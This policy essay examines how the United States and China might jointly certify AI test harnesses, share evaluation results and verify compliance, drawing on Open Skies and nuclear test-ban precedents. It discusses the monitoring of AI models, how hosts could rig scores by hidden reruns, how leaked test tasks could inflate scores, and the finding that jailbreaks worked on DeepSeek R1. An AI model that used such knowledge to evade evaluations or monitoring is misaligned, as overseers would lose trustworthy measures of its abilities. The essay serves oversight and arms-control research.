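Other researchers disagree about some of these remedies, mostly because they make different political assumptions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use with possible AI equivalents. Krawec rates detailed hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, although Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready within a year. An inventory would be easy to write, but Krawec objects that no international body exists that could demand one. She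 gives the highest rating to a public database of company announcements, research papers, shipping records and news reports, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission.

Estimates of how long monitoring devices would take to develop also differ. Harack and colleagues think governments could design and install devices for the networks between chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for the main design of a comparable device. Baker and colleagues stress that the strongest versions would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre, and that precise monitoring might need a device for each of millions of chips. The shorter estimate is probably realistic for a trial at one site but too optimistic for a whole country. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre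 computing in general today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then.

Joint certification is therefore the more mature part of the system. Two governments that certify a harness and watch each other use it can show that a test was fair, but evidence that they tested the right model has to come from inspectors, attested chips, informants and intelligence agencies. Krawec recommends comparing several independent streams of information, as nuclear inspectors do, because a state would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

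This division would weaken one of the main attractions of Open Skies for smaller countries. Canada or Hungary could fly over Russia and see for itself. Either could send witnesses to a certified AI test, but few countries could search for a hidden Chinese or American model. Baker and colleagues suggest that such countries might trust the United States and China to catch each other's violations, because each would have reason to. That would reassure a small country only about violations that one of the two wanted to expose.

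A joint report would have to stay within these limits. Witnesses from both governments could sign a statement that the model with a given fingerprint scored 20% on a given harness on a given date, but not that the country had no model more dangerous than the one tested.

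## Would rival states share test results, and on what terms?

A government that signs a joint report showing that its country's newest model scored 80% on a hacking test tells its rivals that the model is dangerous and perhaps worth stealing. Open Skies members had a similar worry about photographs, so they limited how sharp the pictures could be and then let any member have copies. Pooled test results, which every party could obtain no matter who ran the test, would also need a limit, but it is less clear what the parties should limit.

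### What each side would fear to give away

Testers would worry about their secret tasks leaking to the people who train models, and the risk grows with the number of members sharing them. If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaking the tasks in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 4% a year with two members and about 50% with 34, as many as Open Skies had before the United States left. A leak would also be hard to notice, because the only sign might be that some model did better than expected. Testers could put slightly different file names or figures in each member's copy, so that they could trace the leak if a model reproduced one.

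Test results are themselves sensitive. The American finding that standard jailbreaks usually worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 was a warning to its users, but it was also useful to anyone looking for a model that would help with a crime. The anonymous labels that the Network's institutes used would not work between rivals, because a government that wants to know how dangerous a particular foreign model is needs to know which score belongs to it.

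Delaying disclosure would help with some results. Security researchers who find a fault in a program usually tell its maker first and publish later, often after 90 days, to give the maker time to fix it. A joint commission could treat jailbreaks the same way if the model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can fix it. Delay would help less with a high hacking score, which would still be accurate after 90 days, although newer models may have made it less important.

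Companies would fear for their own secrets. A transcript shows how a model breaks down a problem, and a competitor can train its own model on such transcripts, a method called distillation. Both governments are also moving to tighten export controls on AI. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the United States has introduced new controls to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can hack. American officials who won't let Chinese laboratories rent chips are unlikely to send them anything they could train on, and a Chinese institute might need a licence before sending American testers the record of a hacking test.

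The testers' methods are sensitive too, because a scaffold that elicits the most hacking ability from a model is also a good hacking tool. A rule letting each party use its best scaffold if it hands over the code afterwards would therefore be hardest to agree on for hacking tests, where elicitation matters a great deal.

Governments also don't own most of the models. A state that joined Open Skies could open its airspace without asking the owners of the factories that foreign aircraft would photograph. According to The Wire China, the US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing high-risk models before release. American AI companies can therefore refuse, and the US government can't promise a foreign state results that it has no power to demand. Beijing could probably order a Chinese company to cooperate.

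The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way round this. Its members pass laws that oblige private chemical plants to admit inspectors, and its inspectorate in The Hague has strict rules for protecting business secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who want a similar inspectorate for AI, single out the convention's arrangements for involving industry. The United States would need a similar law for AI companies before it could offer China much.

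### From a pass mark to a full transcript

The parties could share a lot or a little. The levels in the table are an inference from what an AI test records.

| What the parties share | What a rival learns | What the rival must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against a threshold | Which side of the line the model is on | The score, the number of runs, the elicitation |
| Scores with margins of error | How strong the model is, and how quickly new versions improve | How the testers arrived at the score |
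| Full transcripts | How the model solves each task, and the text of the tasks | Whether the host uses the same model elsewhere |
| The tasks themselves | What the testers consider dangerous and how they look for it | Any result the rival cannot reproduce |

The Open Skies limit on image resolution worked because it applied at the camera, which recorded little detail finer than 30 cm. No member had to trust another to blur its images afterwards, and analysts could still examine the images as evidence. An AI test records everything, so someone has to remove detail from the results afterwards. The more detail they remove, the less a rival can check.

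The least detailed result that states could share is pass or fail. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar system for nuclear inspections, in which instruments would measure plutonium from nuclear weapons inside a closed container and show inspectors only a red or green light. Inspectors would learn whether the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium, but not the exact mass, which might have revealed something about the weapon's design. The three parties never put the system into use. One difficulty was that each side had to trust the electronics behind the lights. With AI, the parties could at least certify the program that turns a score into a verdict, along with the rest of the test harness.

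Rival states that shared only whether a model's score crossed a threshold would have to fix that threshold beforehand. If a rival could ask for a verdict at any threshold, it could find the score to within a point in seven questions, because each answer halves the range and 100 halved seven times is less than one. The host would also have to declare every run, because otherwise it could repeat the test and report only a favorable result. Suppose the parties call a model dangerous if it scores 50% or more, the model's true score is 52%, and the standard error of a single run is 2 points. About one run in six would come out below 50%, so a host that secretly made ten runs would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one that looked safe.

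If rival states shared scores with margins of error, they could limit what each score reveals by setting a minimum number of tasks to average over, a fairly natural equivalent of the Open Skies Treaty's limit on image resolution. A single score for 150 hacking tasks would tell a rival little about how the model might attack a particular kind of network. Separate scores for ten kinds of attack would tell it more, though they would be rough with only 15 tasks each. If a model solves half of a large pool of such tasks, the standard error of its score on 15 of them is about 13 percentage points. The parties could agree never to release a score for fewer than 50 tasks. This would protect the host reasonably well, but it would give the rival no more reason to believe the score.

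Institutes can use transcripts to settle a dispute over a score, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did when they compared notes on the maths test. But anyone who has a transcript also has the task, and if the host blacks out the model's commands, a rival can't tell whether the model solved the task honestly. It would be better to limit who reads the transcripts, and where, than to redact them. The host could keep them on its own premises, give visitors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one as soon as the run ended, and let them choose a random sample to read. To shift a score by five points, the host would have to falsify at least 5% of the transcripts. Visitors who read 60 would then have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false transcript, though they would still have to recognise it, perhaps by running the task again.

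A task cannot be partly secret, but the parties can control when it becomes known by releasing each set of tasks when they stop using it. Rivals could then examine last year's test in full and decide how far to trust this year's. The testers would lose little, because they would have to replace the tasks every few months anyway. Biology is the exception, since a task about making a virus spread more easily is still dangerous after the testers retire it.

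### Precedents from nuclear testing

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. American officials, who estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, suspected for years that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries these waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side let the other measure one explosion from close by, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the warhead and calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened as the shock wave crushed it. Both sides could then use the measured explosions to check their seismic estimates. The 1974 treaty took effect in December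 1990, with a new protocol that let the host fit devices to block any signals in the visitors' cables that might reveal the warhead's design. A reference run for AI would work in much the same way, but the 1988 experiment was easier because both sides wanted to know a single quantity, in a unit they already shared.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes closer to pooled results. Its monitoring network, which will have 337 facilities when complete, detects explosions through rock, sea and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna sends the recordings and a list of detected events to any signatory that wants them. The treaty leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and a state that distrusts the centre's analysis can analyse the same recordings itself. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from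 2006 to 2017. But the treaty is not in force, and hosts can stop sending data. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several radiation monitoring stations in Russia stopped transmitting, and a Russian official said that transmission was voluntary.

States can freely pool seismic recordings through the nuclear test-ban organization in Vienna because the recordings don't reveal how a bomb works. AI transcripts do reveal how a model works on a task, so a similar pool would best suit models that anybody can download, since they have no secrets left to protect.

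### What arms-control treaties have managed

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students for two days to work with its treaty data. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance.

Wan and colleagues built the score from six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Two more have a weight of 1.5: whether inspections start automatically or the inspected side can delay or refuse them, and how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors) have lower weights. They regard these as part of a treaty's institutional set-up,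 which does not itself verify anything. Users of their online tool can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
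| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Open Skies scores above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, which Wan and colleagues credit to its automatic triggers and depth of access. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow were equally keen and able to demand strict checks of each other. Agreements with many members score lower, even when they cover equally dangerous weapons. The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly, because it had seven national parties and only Iran's nuclear programme was inspected.

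The scores measure a treaty's provisions, not how well or how long it worked. None of the four highest-scoring agreements is still operating, while Open Skies has 32 members. A state deciding whether to pool AI test results might care more about whether a treaty lasted than about the 22-point gap between Open Skies and START I.

For AI, Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and checks that start automatically are feasible, but deep access to systems and training data is much harder to arrange or justify. On that view, rivals might agree to exchange scores but would rarely share transcripts.

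Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who took part in the same event, propose a more ambitious system, though they leave aside whether a treaty is politically possible. Their inspectorate would run a permanent network to monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Its staff would inspect sites on routine visits, at a member's request or when the data looked odd. Unusual computing activity would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection because, they say, states seldom formally challenge a violator backed by a great power.

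Automatic triggers would also suit test results. The parties could agree to repeat a published test jointly whenever anyone's own repeat gives a result outside the agreed tolerance, without requiring an accusation or a vote. Staffing would be a problem for the inspectorate and anyone else who has to read transcripts, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

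They also found ten clauses in treaties between two states that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors. An AI version could be a promise not to obstruct the other side's tests of any model on public sale. This would be a real concession, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The two governments are discussing something much narrower. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, traces the contacts to the San Francisco summit of 2023. A first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024 dealt with technical risks and global governance. That November, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. In Washington in late September, they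 agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The dialogue was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's chairs and gives 27 November as the date of the next round. No report that this round took place seems to have appeared by 4 December.

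Trump and Xi also met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Open Skies had a dozen annexes, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

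Chinese and American accounts of the agenda for the November AI talks overlap only in part, and none of the proposals described here would oblige either side to show the other its test results. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account close to Chinese state television, lists three aims: agreeing on what counts as a major risk, settling which incidents the two sides must report and how soon, and bringing more countries into the discussion. Bessent added an exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

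The incident channel would raise the disclosure problem on a small scale. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. He expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from the existing safety institutes, and thinks it will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. If American and Chinese testers staffed the channel, they would at least get to know one another, which they have not been able to do through the Network.

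Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident that America is ahead. That confidence might not make Trump willing to share test results, because the country with the better models has less to gain from pooling them, as did the Open Skies members with the better cameras. In Shenzhen Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

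On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives the US government no test results to exchange with rival states.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese experts rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. They did favour working with the United States on safety risks. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested that AI should have safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as civil aviation does.

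### Starting with models anyone can download

Openly released models are the most practical place to begin. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that the United States and China both value these models and would both suffer from a disaster involving one. They add that researchers anywhere can inspect the models, so neither side has to take the other's word. The US government has already tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical experts from both countries that would meet regularly and could later draft shared standards.

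Many of the fears about disclosure do not apply when a company has already published its model. Testers do not need the company's permission, and neither side can substitute another model, because both can fingerprint the same files. The pool would not have to contain transcripts, because any party could make its own.

A first trial could use one American and one Chinese model. Each side's institute would run both through a jointly certified harness and publish all four scores. The results below are invented.

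| Tester | American model | Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Chinese institute | 52% | 54% | −2 points |

Each institute has found its own country's model stronger. Their measurements of one model's lead over the other differ by 10 − (−2), or 12 points. This difference is useful because favouritism would change it, but a fault that lowered all of one institute's scores equally would not. With 150 shared tasks, ten attempts at each and the mix of difficulty assumed earlier, the standard error is about 0.6 points for each score and about 1.2 for the difference, so chance could not produce a difference of 12.

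But the gap alone would not prove favouritism. A small difference in the harness can affect two models very differently, as the option to give up did in the Network's hacking exercise. The institutes would have to compare transcripts to find the cause. With downloadable models, they could do this without exposing a company's secrets, and they could practise handling such disputes before one arose over a more important model.

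A detailed list of weaknesses is more dangerous to share for an open model than for a closed one. A developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers but can't repair copies that other people have downloaded, so the list stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the model. Loke and Casper add that researchers have modified open models for harmful purposes on small budgets, which makes testing whether a model refuses harmful requests less informative than testing what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The parties could publish overall scores and share the rest only between the two institutes.

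The choice of models would also be political. Chinese companies' models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, so Beijing might see a programme confined to open models as aimed mainly at China. Testing equal numbers of American and Chinese models would ease that concern a little. The trial would also leave out the strongest models, but open models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months.

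### Vetoes and exits

Open Skies members made decisions by consensus, and any member could leave on six months' notice. Consensus persuaded cautious governments to join, because nobody could change the rules on disclosure without their agreement. But it also allowed a dispute over Cyprus to block all decisions for a year and a half. The treaty could go that long without new camera rules, but an AI testing agreement would need faster decisions because test tasks can go out of date within months.

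When the parties to the Open Skies Treaty disagreed over flight quotas, the previous year's distribution stayed in force. The same rule would work badly for AI tests, because a state that wanted an easy test could block every new set of tasks and keep the old one, which its developers might have studied for a year. A certificate that expired on a fixed date would remove this advantage, but it would also let a state end the arrangement by refusing to agree. The parties might do better to keep consensus for changes to what leaves the host's premises, and let a technical group replace tasks unless a majority objected. A government loses little by being outvoted on a set of programming problems if it still has a veto over who sees its models' transcripts.

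Easy exit poses a different risk, because a state that leaves keeps whatever it has received. Russia had a similar concern after the United States left Open Skies, and asked the remaining members not to pass pictures to the Americans. With AI tests, a state could join, collect the other side's secret tasks and withdraw. The parties can reduce this risk by exchanging tasks in small, equal batches. If each side hands over 300 tasks in six rounds of 50, and starts a new round only after both have completed the last, a state that leaves is never more than 50 tasks ahead.
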